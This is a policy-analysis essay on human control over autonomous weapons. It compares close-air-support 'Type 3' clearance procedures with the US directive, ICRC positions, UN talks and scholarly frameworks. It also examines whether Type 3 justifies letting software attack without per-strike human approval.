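The final wording on control seems to have satisfied states that wanted very different things. According to the United Nations, Greece accepted a late change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" on the understanding that humans would exercise the control, and Türkiye stated for the record that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase.

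The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, a week after the report's adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide the forms of human control. A state with that freedom could accept limits on time and area in principle and still set them as widely as it liked.

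Neither the December draft nor the American directive uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The GGE on LAWS wrote "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners and a German foundation held a side event at the September session on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

### Type 3 beside the four texts

The table uses the 2014 rules for Type 3, the 2023 directive, the ICRC's 2021 position and the December 2025 UN draft, which is more specific than the public statements about the final draft.

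| | Type 3 | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC and SIPRI report, 2020 | ICRC position, 2021 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Controller may set a window | Within what commander and operator intend | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Area | Controller may set a boundary | Within what commander and operator intend | Limit | Limit | Defined perimeter |
| Target set | Particular targets, agreed through correlation | No general limit on type | Limit on type | Objects military by nature; no targeting of people | Limit on type; military objects only |
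| Number of attacks | No set number | No set number | Limit on effects | Limit on scale | Limit on number |
| Confirmation by the receiver | Crew read back the limits and confirm the targets | None; weapon must stop or ask if it cannot keep within the limits | None | None | None |
| Monitoring | Controller follows by eye, radio or data link | Feedback on system status; supervision only for some weapons | User supervises | Effective human supervision | Understandable interfaces; no duty to watch each engagement |
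| Power to stop | Controller or anyone else may call an abort before release | Procedures for deactivation; power to stop an engagement only for supervised weapons | Deactivation and intervention | Timely intervention and deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |

The biggest difference is in the target set. A limit on type restricts the software to a class of target, such as armoured vehicles. Under Type 3, the crew usually know from correlation which particular vehicles they may attack. If a sixth vehicle had joined the five that the A-10 pilots counted in the earlier example, the pilots would have had reason to ask about it. Software searching for a class of vehicle would have no basis for flagging the sixth unless an engineer had limited it to five.

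The three civilian texts contain nothing like readback either. A weapon cannot confirm intent, but it could transmit its stored boundary and time so that the operator could compare them with the order. Crews already do something similar when they read back coordinates from the weapon itself before a bomb-on-coordinate attack. This check would reveal a mistyped boundary with little extra work, but not a correctly entered boundary drawn around the wrong people.

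Type 3 also requires the supported unit's battle staff to approve the targeting data and the crew to report when they start and finish. None of the other texts requires a second person to check the target before activation. The UN draft refers to a responsible chain of command and to human assessment of legal obligations, which a single officer could carry out alone. Its provisions come largely from humanitarian law, so they do little to protect friendly troops. A unit could respect every limit in the draft and still send a munition into an area that its own side had just entered. The American directive comes closer to addressing this risk, because the Department wants to minimise "unintended engagements", which include attacks on anyone the commander did not mean to attack.

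The rules for autonomous weapons are stricter than Type 3 control in other respects. The UN draft includes a limit on the number of engagements, whereas a Type 3 crew may attack as often as they judge necessary. If each munition has one warhead, the number launched sets that limit. An uncrewed aircraft with eight missiles needs an explicit limit, and the commander would presumably want a lower one where the targets are uncertain.

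The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would also exclude missions that Type 3 permits. The B-52 in the Joint Chiefs' example attacks infantry in a tree line, but the ICRC would forbid an autonomous weapon from picking out the same soldiers. Its 2021 position justifies the ban first on ethical grounds, then by the need to protect civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

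Both the directive and the UN draft call for testing in realistic conditions and for operators who understand the weapon's limitations. The GGE on LAWS also asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The doctrine for Type 3 assumes such assurances, which come from the qualification of controllers and pilots.

### In, on and out of the loop

Limits on time, area and target restrict what a weapon may do. Other schemes grade what the person does, and the most familiar of these uses the image of a control loop. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes a human as in the loop if the weapon attacks only on a human command, on the loop if it attacks by itself under the supervision of a person who can override it, and out of the loop if it attacks without any human input.

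In Type 3 control, the pilot decides on each release and is therefore in the loop. The controller, who is in a different place and can abort but need not speak again, is on the loop. If the radio fails, the controller can no longer intervene, but the pilot still decides on each release. If software replaced the pilot, a radio failure would leave no human in or on the loop. These terms also don't distinguish between limits on time, area or target. A supervisor is "on the loop" whether the munitions search one field for two minutes or a province for a day.

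### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, draws finer distinctions in a 2016 chapter, "Staying in the Loop".

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
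5. Software selects the target and attacks without any human involvement.

Sharkey expects the person at the first level to know the situation in the target area when the attack starts, have time to think about whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, be able to notice changes, and have a quick way to abort. The second level can meet these conditions if the person deliberates over the list of targets. Sharkey distrusts the third level because people tend to accept what the software proposes, and rejects the fourth because the attack goes ahead if nobody objects in time.

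These conditions are hard to meet even in ordinary close air support. The controller at Nasiriyah started the attack himself and could abort it, but he did not know what was in the target area. The crew of the B-1B in Zabul had about 20 minutes and a sensor trained on the ridge, but they too lacked the knowledge Sharkey asks for. A pilot on a Type 3 bomb-on-target mission may come close to level 1, because the pilot can look at each vehicle and think before firing.

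For the controller, Type 3 resembles level 4, with the crew in place of the software. The controller can veto the next attack but need not approve it. The main difference is that a person supervising missile defences may have seconds to veto an attack, while the river controller had minutes. The level does not show whether either person receives the information that would justify a veto.

### Levels matched to the weapon and the place

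Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They start from the premise that a person should act as a safeguard when the weapon fails, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

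Amoroso and Tamburrini then propose rules that set a minimum level of human control based on features such as the weapon's task, the kind of target, how predictable the surroundings are and what the software can do. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets over the sea may need only a human veto, because a person would be too slow to approve each shot and the target is an object. A munition that looks for vehicles in a town would need a person to choose the target. They apply the stricter levels by default unless states have agreed on an exception.

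This approach is much closer than the loop to how commanders choose between Types 1, 2 and 3, since the same aircraft may need a different type in the next valley. But the Joint Chiefs leave the choice to the supported commander on the day, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the rules beforehand. Commanders also no longer have a default type of control, while the proposed rules would include one. An agreed default protects against hurried decisions by commanders, but it will be wrong for some situations that the negotiators did not foresee. For weapons whose errors commanders do not yet understand well, having a default seems better.

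### The CNAS principles

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, has avoided defining levels of human control. In a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre asked that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and that designers test the weapon and armed forces train its operators. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, followed in 2021 with *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, which relies mainly on human responsibility under a chain of command.

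Armed forces can apply principles like these to any weapon, which makes them easy to adopt, but they give a supervisor less help in deciding whether ten minutes is too long. A Type 3 controller works under both kinds of rule, with a general responsibility to the commander and a specific time window that the crew have repeated back.

| Scheme | What it grades | Controller under Type 3 | Pilot under Type 3 | Software replaces the pilot |
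|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Whether a person must act, may override, or neither | On the loop | In the loop | On the loop while the link works, then out of it |
| Sharkey | Who selects the target and whether a person must act before the attack | Like level 4, with more time | Level 1 if the pilot can see and judge the target | Level 4 while the link works, then level 5 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Which level a weapon needs in a given use | Depends on target and surroundings | Depends on target and surroundings | Veto alone only for agreed exceptions |
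| CNAS | No levels; responsibility and information | Must know enough to judge the attack | Must know enough to judge the attack | Falls on the person who activates the weapon |

### Which of these rules bind anyone

The 2023 directive is an internal order that binds the U.S. Department of Defense, which can revise it. A foreign government or an injured civilian cannot enforce it. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine on Type 3 control has a similar reach. The ICRC position, the SIPRI report, and the schemes proposed by Sharkey, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, and by CNAS bind nobody unless a state adopts them.

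Existing humanitarian law requires states to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in attack, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also review new weapons for legality. The United States has not joined it, but its Defense Department reviews weapons under its own rules. None of this law sets a maximum duration, area or number of engagements for an autonomous weapon.

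The experts' report of September 2026 does not bind states either. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that it did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a good enough basis to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so at the convention's review conference in November. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Until a treaty exists, each armed force will decide for itself how long and how widely its autonomous weapons may search.

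## Does Type 3 justify clearing a machine? The argument premise by premise

Under Type 3 control, a person on the ground approves a set of attacks in advance, and armed forces treat this as a normal way to use aircraft. Anyone who wants to field autonomous weapons could cite it as a precedent. The argument would go as follows.

1. Type 3 gives people adequate control over an engagement, although the controller does not approve each attack.
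2. It is adequate because of four safeguards: stated limits, correlation, monitoring and the power to abort.
3. Armed forces can apply the same safeguards to an autonomous weapon.
4. People can therefore control an autonomous weapon adequately without approving each attack.

The conclusion follows only if "adequate" means the same thing throughout the argument and the four safeguards fully explain why Type 3 works, and both conditions are doubtful.

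### Who has argued this way

Hardly anyone appears to have made this argument by name or answered it. Writers on autonomous weapons often discuss air defence systems and loitering munitions, but seldom discuss the types of control in close air support. Parts of the argument have been published.

The argument's general form comes from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), who warned against defining meaningful human control so strictly that it has rarely or never existed in war. Since the catapult, soldiers have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area and without being able to recall them after launch. On this view, a person supervising an autonomous weapon needs no more control than commanders have always had, and Type 3 looks like a good example of how loose that control can be.

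Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, quotes this passage and proposes a test close to a Type 3 clearance for machines. Cook, a U.S. Air Force lawyer, wants legal reviewers to assess how much time may pass between the loss of direct human control and the last possible strike, how large and how populated the area is, and how much the weapon must establish before it strikes, which Cook calls discernment. An air-to-air missile that can chase a target for a few minutes does better on time than a planned American vessel that could reportedly hunt submarines for 90 days without human contact. A land mine does badly on both time and discernment, because it stays armed indefinitely and explodes under anyone who sets it off.

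Two of Cook's three factors, time and area, are familiar Type 3 limits, and the third, discernment, takes the place of the pilot. But Cook lets a strong result on one factor make up for a weak result on another, so a weapon with poor discernment could pass because it searches only briefly. In the earlier search example, a munition that searched busy roads for one minute still had a 27 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. None of the three factors measures whether the weapon's target is the one the operator intended.

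Other writers borrow different military relationships. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, models human control on the legal rule that holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes advance control directives, which people would write before deploying an autonomous weapon. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects such weapons to comply with the law of war if engineers design them responsibly and commanders apply suitable control measures. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces may permissibly use some weapons that nobody oversees during the attack. Deptula and Wood reach much the same conclusion as the argument from Type 3, but without the comparison to close air support.

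An advocate could also cite existing machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot among weapons that can engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Armed forces have had them for decades, so the advocate wouldn't have to argue from a comparison with a pilot. But these systems mostly defend ships, bases and troops against missiles and aircraft, and the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Type 3 is a more tempting precedent because it covers attacks on ground targets near friendly troops, and sometimes near civilians.

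### What a single clearance proves

A pilot still decides on every release under Type 3, so the controller's single clearance is only part of human control, contrary to the argument's assumption.

DiNapoli (2026), a U.S. Army lawyer, uses cruise control in *The End of the Loop* to show how this kind of confusion arises. A driver whose car adjusts its own speed to the traffic ahead is in the loop if the process is the whole drive, including steering and the decision to switch the system on, but only on the loop if the process is just the control of speed and distance. DiNapoli concludes that the loop is a poor guide for policy, partly because people can choose where to draw its boundary.

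The boundary matters in the same way under Type 3, where the controller is on the loop and the pilot is in it. Armed forces judged Type 3 adequate with both people involved, so their judgement does not show that it would be adequate without the pilot. DiNapoli also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers people out of the loop if they only give the initial order. By that standard, a controller who said "cleared to engage" to a machine would be out of the loop.

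The advocate can partly answer that approving each attack does not guarantee control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the observation that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement. The bombing in Zabul, which a controller had cleared separately, is further evidence. But the weakness of separate clearances does not show that an attack is safe when nobody examines the target.

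Type 3 may be better suited to preventing friendly fire than to protecting civilians. The types of control were designed mainly to prevent friendly fire, and friendly troops can help by reporting their positions, carrying radios and strobes, and marking their vehicles. CNA found that American forces reduced friendly fire relatively early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, partly because friendly units could share information with each other. Civilian casualties remained a problem for much longer. If the battle staff know where every platoon is, they can use a line along a river to exclude all of them from the attack, but they get no such position reports from civilians.

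The Joint Chiefs of Staff also intend the types to limit collateral damage, but the supported commander assesses the risk to civilians under every type. Once the attack is under way, the crew or a scout near the target is usually best placed to notice a civilian. Protecting civilians under Type 3 therefore depends heavily on the commander's assessment and on these observers, not just on the single clearance.

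### What the crew add

The most serious objection to the argument is that its list of safeguards leaves out the crew. A controller using Type 3 clears a trained person who has legal duties and can refuse. "Cleared to engage" is permission to attack, so a pilot who sees children beside a vehicle can break off without asking. A pilot who knowingly attacks civilians commits a crime. Type 3 therefore divides judgement between two people who often know different things. Software has no legal duties, and according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American position is that human responsibility cannot pass to a machine. If software replaces the pilot, either another person has to take over the pilot's share of the judgement or nobody exercises it.

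Crews do not always use this power well. CNA describes an attack near Basra on 28 March 2003, five days after the one at Nasiriyah. Two A-10 pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was an identification panel marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them friendly forces were well clear. The pilots decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked. They killed one British soldier, wounded four and destroyed two vehicles.

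The pilots at Basra noticed the right clue and asked the right question, but they discounted what they had seen after getting a wrong answer from the ground. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped shooting when they saw brightly coloured clothes. Human crews are clearly imperfect safeguards, but both of these crews reacted to something that their orders had not told them to look for. An engineer can program software to hold fire when it detects an orange panel, or when its confidence in a target falls below some threshold. But the threshold does not help when the software is confidently wrong.

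An advocate could reply that controllers trust a pilot they have never met because the pilot is qualified, and that armed forces could qualify software too. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presents "meaningful human certification" as a possible alternative to meaningful human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the military awards a contract, so that commanders and Congress share evidence about where a system is trustworthy and when it is likely to fail. This is a good idea, and it could have corrected the B-1B crew's false belief in Zabul about what their sensor could detect. But certification tests recognition better than judgement. A tester can measure how often software mistakes a lorry for a tank in rain, but cannot easily test what it will do when a battle plan fails in a way nobody foresaw.

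Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take the comparison with human subordinates further. They regard meaningful human control as too close to micromanagement and propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to choose how to carry it out. A Type 3 crew works in much this way. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. For several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine and its role.

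Suppose the vehicles in the river example stop at minute 50 and their crews climb out with their hands up. The time window is still open and the vehicles are still north of the river, but the Harrier pilots would know that the attack no longer had a purpose, and the law would forbid them to attack soldiers who had surrendered. A munition that only recognises armoured vehicles would continue the attack. More capable software might recognise surrender, or request instructions when the situation no longer fits its orders. That would narrow the gap in understanding, but the software would still have no legal duty, so the person who activated it would need some way to fulfil the duty the pilot would have had.

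### Replacing the crew with software

A practical way to test the precedent is to take attacks that controllers already clear, replace the crew with software and see what is lost. The sample missions described earlier suit this test because the Joint Chiefs use them to teach the procedures.

In the Type 2 attack on the trench, the F/A-18 crews released on the controller's coordinates without seeing the enemy. Software could do nearly all of their work. It could send back the coordinates stored in the bomb, compare the target with the known positions of friendly troops, and hold the weapon until the controller cleared the pass. The controller would lose two people who might question the position for a reason the software did not check. But a person would still have chosen the target and approved that particular release, so the aircraft would not be an autonomous weapon.

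The Type 2 attack on two armoured personnel carriers is harder, because the crew had to find the target. Their answer about the L-shaped building was good evidence that they were looking at the right crossroads, since they could hardly have known which way the building pointed otherwise. Software could give the same answer from a stored map while its camera was aimed somewhere else. To know what the machine had found, the controller would need the live picture with the two vehicles marked on it.

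With that picture, the controller could make a real decision on each attack, and might know more than a controller who had only the crew's description. If the controller had only the machine's report of two armoured vehicles and its request for clearance, there would be little reason to say no. The words and the number of clearances would be the same in both cases.

In the Type 3 attack on the mechanized company, the A-10 pilots chose among five agreed vehicles and could look at each one before firing. If software replaced the pilots, no person would need to look at a vehicle between "cleared to engage" and the impact. The controller could watch a video feed, but would have to notice a problem and interrupt to stop the attack. If the controller couldn't tell what a vehicle was and did nothing, the attack would continue, whereas a careful pilot with the same doubt would not fire.

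The B-52 crew could bomb a tree line under Type 3 without seeing any enemy soldiers because the controller had already chosen the target. The crew chose only the bombs, the spacing and the timing. An advocate might cite this case to argue that software need not see its target either. Software could take over the crew's choices with little loss, but the result would be closer to an artillery barrage than to an autonomous weapon.

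| Attack | Who chooses the target | What the crew add | With software instead of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 on coordinates: trench under cloud | Controller | A check that the position is plausible | Nearly the same control, and no autonomous weapon |
| Type 2 on a target the crew must find: two carriers | Controller, from what the crew find | A description the controller can test | Control depends on what the controller can see of the machine's evidence |
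| Type 3 on coordinates: tree line | Controller | Choice of bombs, spacing and timing | Nearly the same control over the target, and no autonomous weapon |
| Type 3 where the crew choose vehicles: mechanized company | Crew, within an agreed group | A look at each vehicle before firing | Nobody has to look at the vehicle before the weapon strikes |

Type 3 therefore supports replacing the crew with a machine when the controller has already chosen the target. It gives much less support when the machine would choose the target, which is the only case in which the weapon would be autonomous.

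### Correlation with a machine

Designing the weapon around the safeguards might repair the argument. The stated limits are the easiest to transfer, since software can follow a clock and a map boundary more reliably than a tired pilot can. Correlation is harder. In the A-10 mission, people described to each other what they saw and could discover that they disagreed, but an operator cannot tell from the label "armoured vehicle" alone what a munition is treating as a target.

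In one workable version, the weapon would transmit its picture of the staging area with five vehicles marked. The reconnaissance team would confirm those five, and the software would attack only them. It would have to track each vehicle continuously, and if it lost one behind smoke or a building, it could not attack that vehicle until a person confirmed it again. This preserves much of Type 3. But under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that attacks only a specific group selected by an operator is semi-autonomous. At least by the American definition, then, the best copy of Type 3 is not the kind of weapon the argument was meant to justify.

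To monitor a weapon and abort its attack, a supervisor needs a working link and enough time to use it. Cook's reasons why armed forces want fully autonomous weapons suggest that supervisors would often lack one or the other. Some attacks come too fast for people to respond, and some involve more targets than a person can sort out. In both cases a supervisor has a link but too little time. Other attacks take place where the enemy is jamming communications or where a signal would give away a secret mission, so there may be no link at all. According to Cook, the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can search for two and a half hours outside any operator's control.

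The Type 3 controller can also lose contact, and the radio failure described earlier is a weakness of the procedure, but the pilots would still be looking at the vehicles. A designer could keep the safeguard in an autonomous weapon by making it stop whenever its link failed. The enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming the link, so commanders would be under pressure to switch that feature off. An advocate who wants a weapon that works under jamming therefore can't also rely on monitoring and abort to make it acceptable.

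### Eight targets and a hundred

Scale changes the comparison even if the software is good. Suppose the software chooses the wrong target 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the formula used earlier for civilian vehicles gives a 15 percent chance of at least one wrong attack over eight targets, roughly the number a few aircraft might attack under one Type 3 clearance. Over 100 targets, the chance is 87 percent. To hold the risk at 15 percent over 100 targets, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.16 percent, or one in 620.

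The same formula applies to pilots, who also make mistakes, so it is an argument against large clearances rather than against software. But a flight of aircraft carries a limited number of weapons, and its pilots take time over each attack. Software removes both limits. Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator* describes a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator set the objectives and authorised force for a group of drones, and the software flew them in formation and guided them onto their targets. The software's maker calls using one pilot per drone obsolete. A supervisor would not know from the words "cleared to engage" that the same permission now covered twelve times as many attacks.

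Assuming that errors are independent is also generous. In both of the friendly-fire strikes examined earlier, one false belief about who was there made every attack wrong. Munitions running the same software would also share mistakes, including the biases that AI systems reproduce from their training data (JURIST, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, 2026).

The table compares independent errors with a single shared mistake that has a 2 percent chance of being present. In both cases, 2 percent of attacks go wrong on average.

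| | 8 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: chance of at least one wrong attack | 15 percent | 87 percent |
| Shared mistake: chance of at least one wrong attack | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Shared mistake: number of wrong attacks if it occurs | 8 | 100 |
| Average number of wrong attacks, in either case | 0.16 | 2 |

The software could have the same average error rate in tests whether its errors were scattered or came in clusters. A commander who knew only that rate could not tell whether to expect an occasional wrong attack or, once in fifty missions, a disaster, and would have to ask the testers whether the errors were clustered.

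The power to abort is most useful when the attacks share a mistake. If the eight attacks come two minutes apart and an observer realises after the second that the vehicles are friendly, an abort saves the other six. If the errors were independent, stopping after one wrong attack would mostly prevent correct ones. Attacks under Type 3 usually follow one another, so people can learn from the result of one before the next. If eight munitions strike within the same few seconds, the observer learns of the mistake too late to save anyone. A rule that spaced out the first few attacks, and required a person to look at the results before the rest went ahead, would recover some of that protection but lose some of the surprise that makes a mass attack attractive.

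### What the law counts as an attack

The argument from Type 3 assumes that one human decision can cover several attacks. Whether the law allows this depends partly on what counts as an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence. The definition does not specify how long an attack may last, how many weapons it may involve, or where one attack ends and the next begins.

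Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. They, or others involved, must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

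In a Type 3 engagement, the supported commander, battle staff, controller and pilots plausibly share these duties, and the pilots can cancel an attack if they see something wrong.

The Joint Chiefs treat each run as an attack and the whole series as an engagement, while CNAS (2021) defines an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. Military usage doesn't settle the legal question of what counts as one attack. Under a narrow reading of the treaty, each release is a separate attack, and somebody has to decide on each one. Under a broad reading, the whole ten minutes is one attack, and the decision to start it may be enough. When they joined the treaty, several NATO states, including the United Kingdom, gave the broad reading some support by declaring that the military gain from an attack should be judged for the attack as a whole.

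With a crew on board, lawyers hardly need to choose between these readings. The pilots verify the target and decide on each run, so the engagement can satisfy both. The choice becomes important when software replaces the crew. Under the narrow reading, either the person who activates the weapon has decided on all eight attacks in advance, or nobody has decided on some of them. Under the broad reading, one decision is enough, but the person making it must have done everything feasible to verify what the weapon would hit over the whole period. Someone who has just confirmed five vehicles knows a good deal about that, while someone who sends a munition to search a valley for six hours knows only what kind of object it should attack.

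The broad reading also has limits. Article 51 prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single target, so a commander could not avoid checking each target by drawing a boundary around a whole district and calling it one attack.

The duty to cancel is the hardest to transfer. The treaty applies it when a problem "becomes apparent", which implies that somebody could notice, as a pilot on a Type 3 bomb-on-target mission could. If nobody is watching a munition, a problem may never become apparent, and it would be odd if a commander could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information. A better interpretation is that the other duties become more demanding when cancellation is impossible. The commander should then limit the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time, or use another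 weapon. Where a communications link exists, watching the munition may also be one of the feasible precautions.

McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* reaches a compatible conclusion. Humanitarian law requires no particular type or degree of human intervention, but people must be able to intervene enough to meet their usual obligations. Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons need not dispute this. By Cook's account, Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* holds that these weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that armed forces can use them lawfully or unlawfully, like any other weapon. The law therefore allows for the possibility that a person can adequately control an autonomous weapon, but Type 3 does little to show this, because the pilots perform many of the legal duties in question.

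### Control spread across the targeting process

An advocate could respond that the argument focuses on the wrong stage of control, since most of the decisions that determine whom a weapon hits come long before the attack. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) gives the fullest account of this view, based on NATO doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

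Ekelhof describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. Commanders set objectives and restrictions, and staff then develop, check and rank possible targets. Next they match a weapon to each target and estimate the civilian harm. The commander approves the list and assigns the targets to units. The units plan and carry out the attacks in the fifth phase, the only one in which weapons are used. Finally, staff assess the results and use them to plan the next round. One American intelligence official told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

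People therefore exercise control at many points, and software can weaken it at any of them. A program that decides which images an analyst sees, or labels a vehicle as hostile, may influence the choice of target more than the program that steers the missile. Ekelhof compares studying only the weapon to doing a jigsaw puzzle while looking at one corner through a straw. A more recent article on Just Security likewise describes control as a series of human judgements across a system's life rather than a single act by one person.

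This account strengthens the argument from Type 3 by explaining that a controller need not approve each weapon separately because the commander and staff have already shaped the attack. It also suggests safeguards that the argument omits, such as checking the intelligence again shortly before release.

This is less reassuring in close air support. Ekelhof mainly describes deliberate targeting, where staff may spend months studying an enemy system. For targets that appear too late for that, armed forces use a compressed version of the same steps, called dynamic targeting. Ekelhof expects most of the analysis to apply there too, but does not address the special problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic targeting. For a target like the machine gun in the tree line, the first four phases shrink to a few minutes of conversation between a company commander, a controller and perhaps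 a distant battle staff. At Nasiriyah, they consisted largely of a controller asking one officer a question.

Spreading control also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. Ekelhof accepts that autonomous technology could leave nobody accountable if armed forces introduce it carelessly, and that earlier decisions limit what people can do later. Those who want tighter rules would add a requirement at the end of the chain. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want graded rules like those described earlier to determine the human control that the law requires "on each single use" of a weapon. This is compatible with Ekelhof's account, because commanders can exercise control throughout the process and still need someone to check the target before the weapon strikes.

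### Lewis and the trigger pull

Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's report, goes further than Ekelhof and doubts that governments should focus on human control at all. He recommends that they focus on the outcome, fewer attacks on the wrong people. Citing the misidentifications in Afghanistan, he proposes a safety net of better planning, testing, policy and lessons from operations, whereas many delegates at the UN talks seemed to think that a person making the final decision would protect civilians.

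The most striking evidence is a study of air strikes in Afghanistan, which found that drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. This surprised many people, because drones can watch a target for hours and carry small, precise weapons. Lewis attributes the difference to the process around the drone, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. He also finds several chances to prevent the mistake in the Patriot case before the launch. For example, planners had set no safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the crew did not report the engagement to a higher headquarters that might have known more.

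If Lewis is right, the argument from Type 3 starts from the wrong question, because how often the whole arrangement kills the wrong people matters more than how many attacks one clearance covers. An autonomous weapon with a lower error rate than a human crew could then be the better choice, and Lewis suggests that using it might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57.

Critics of this approach include the British campaign group Article 36, which holds that a person must at least activate the weapon for a particular engagement and that systems without this control are unacceptable. CNA also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks people will probably need to control the final step as well as the earlier ones, or be able to countermand it.

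Lewis's own cases give some support to these critics. In all three of the American civilian casualty cases in the report, a person made the final decision wrongly, but in Uruzgan the pilots, at the end of the chain, recognised the mistake and stopped. The drone figures come from one period of one war, as Lewis acknowledges, and the drones had human crews, so the figures show how much the earlier steps matter but not that the final human decision can be removed. Judging by outcomes also requires error rates that commanders will not have until they have used the weapon in similar places. Until then, someone has to decide on incomplete evidence how much human control to require.

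Lewis proposes starting with easier environments, such as under water or in air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart from targets, and learning from those before trying harder ones. Friendly fire would remain a danger in air defence, as it was with the Patriot. If machines were cleared in that order, attacking ground targets close to friendly troops, perhaps with civilians on the same road, would be among the last tasks.
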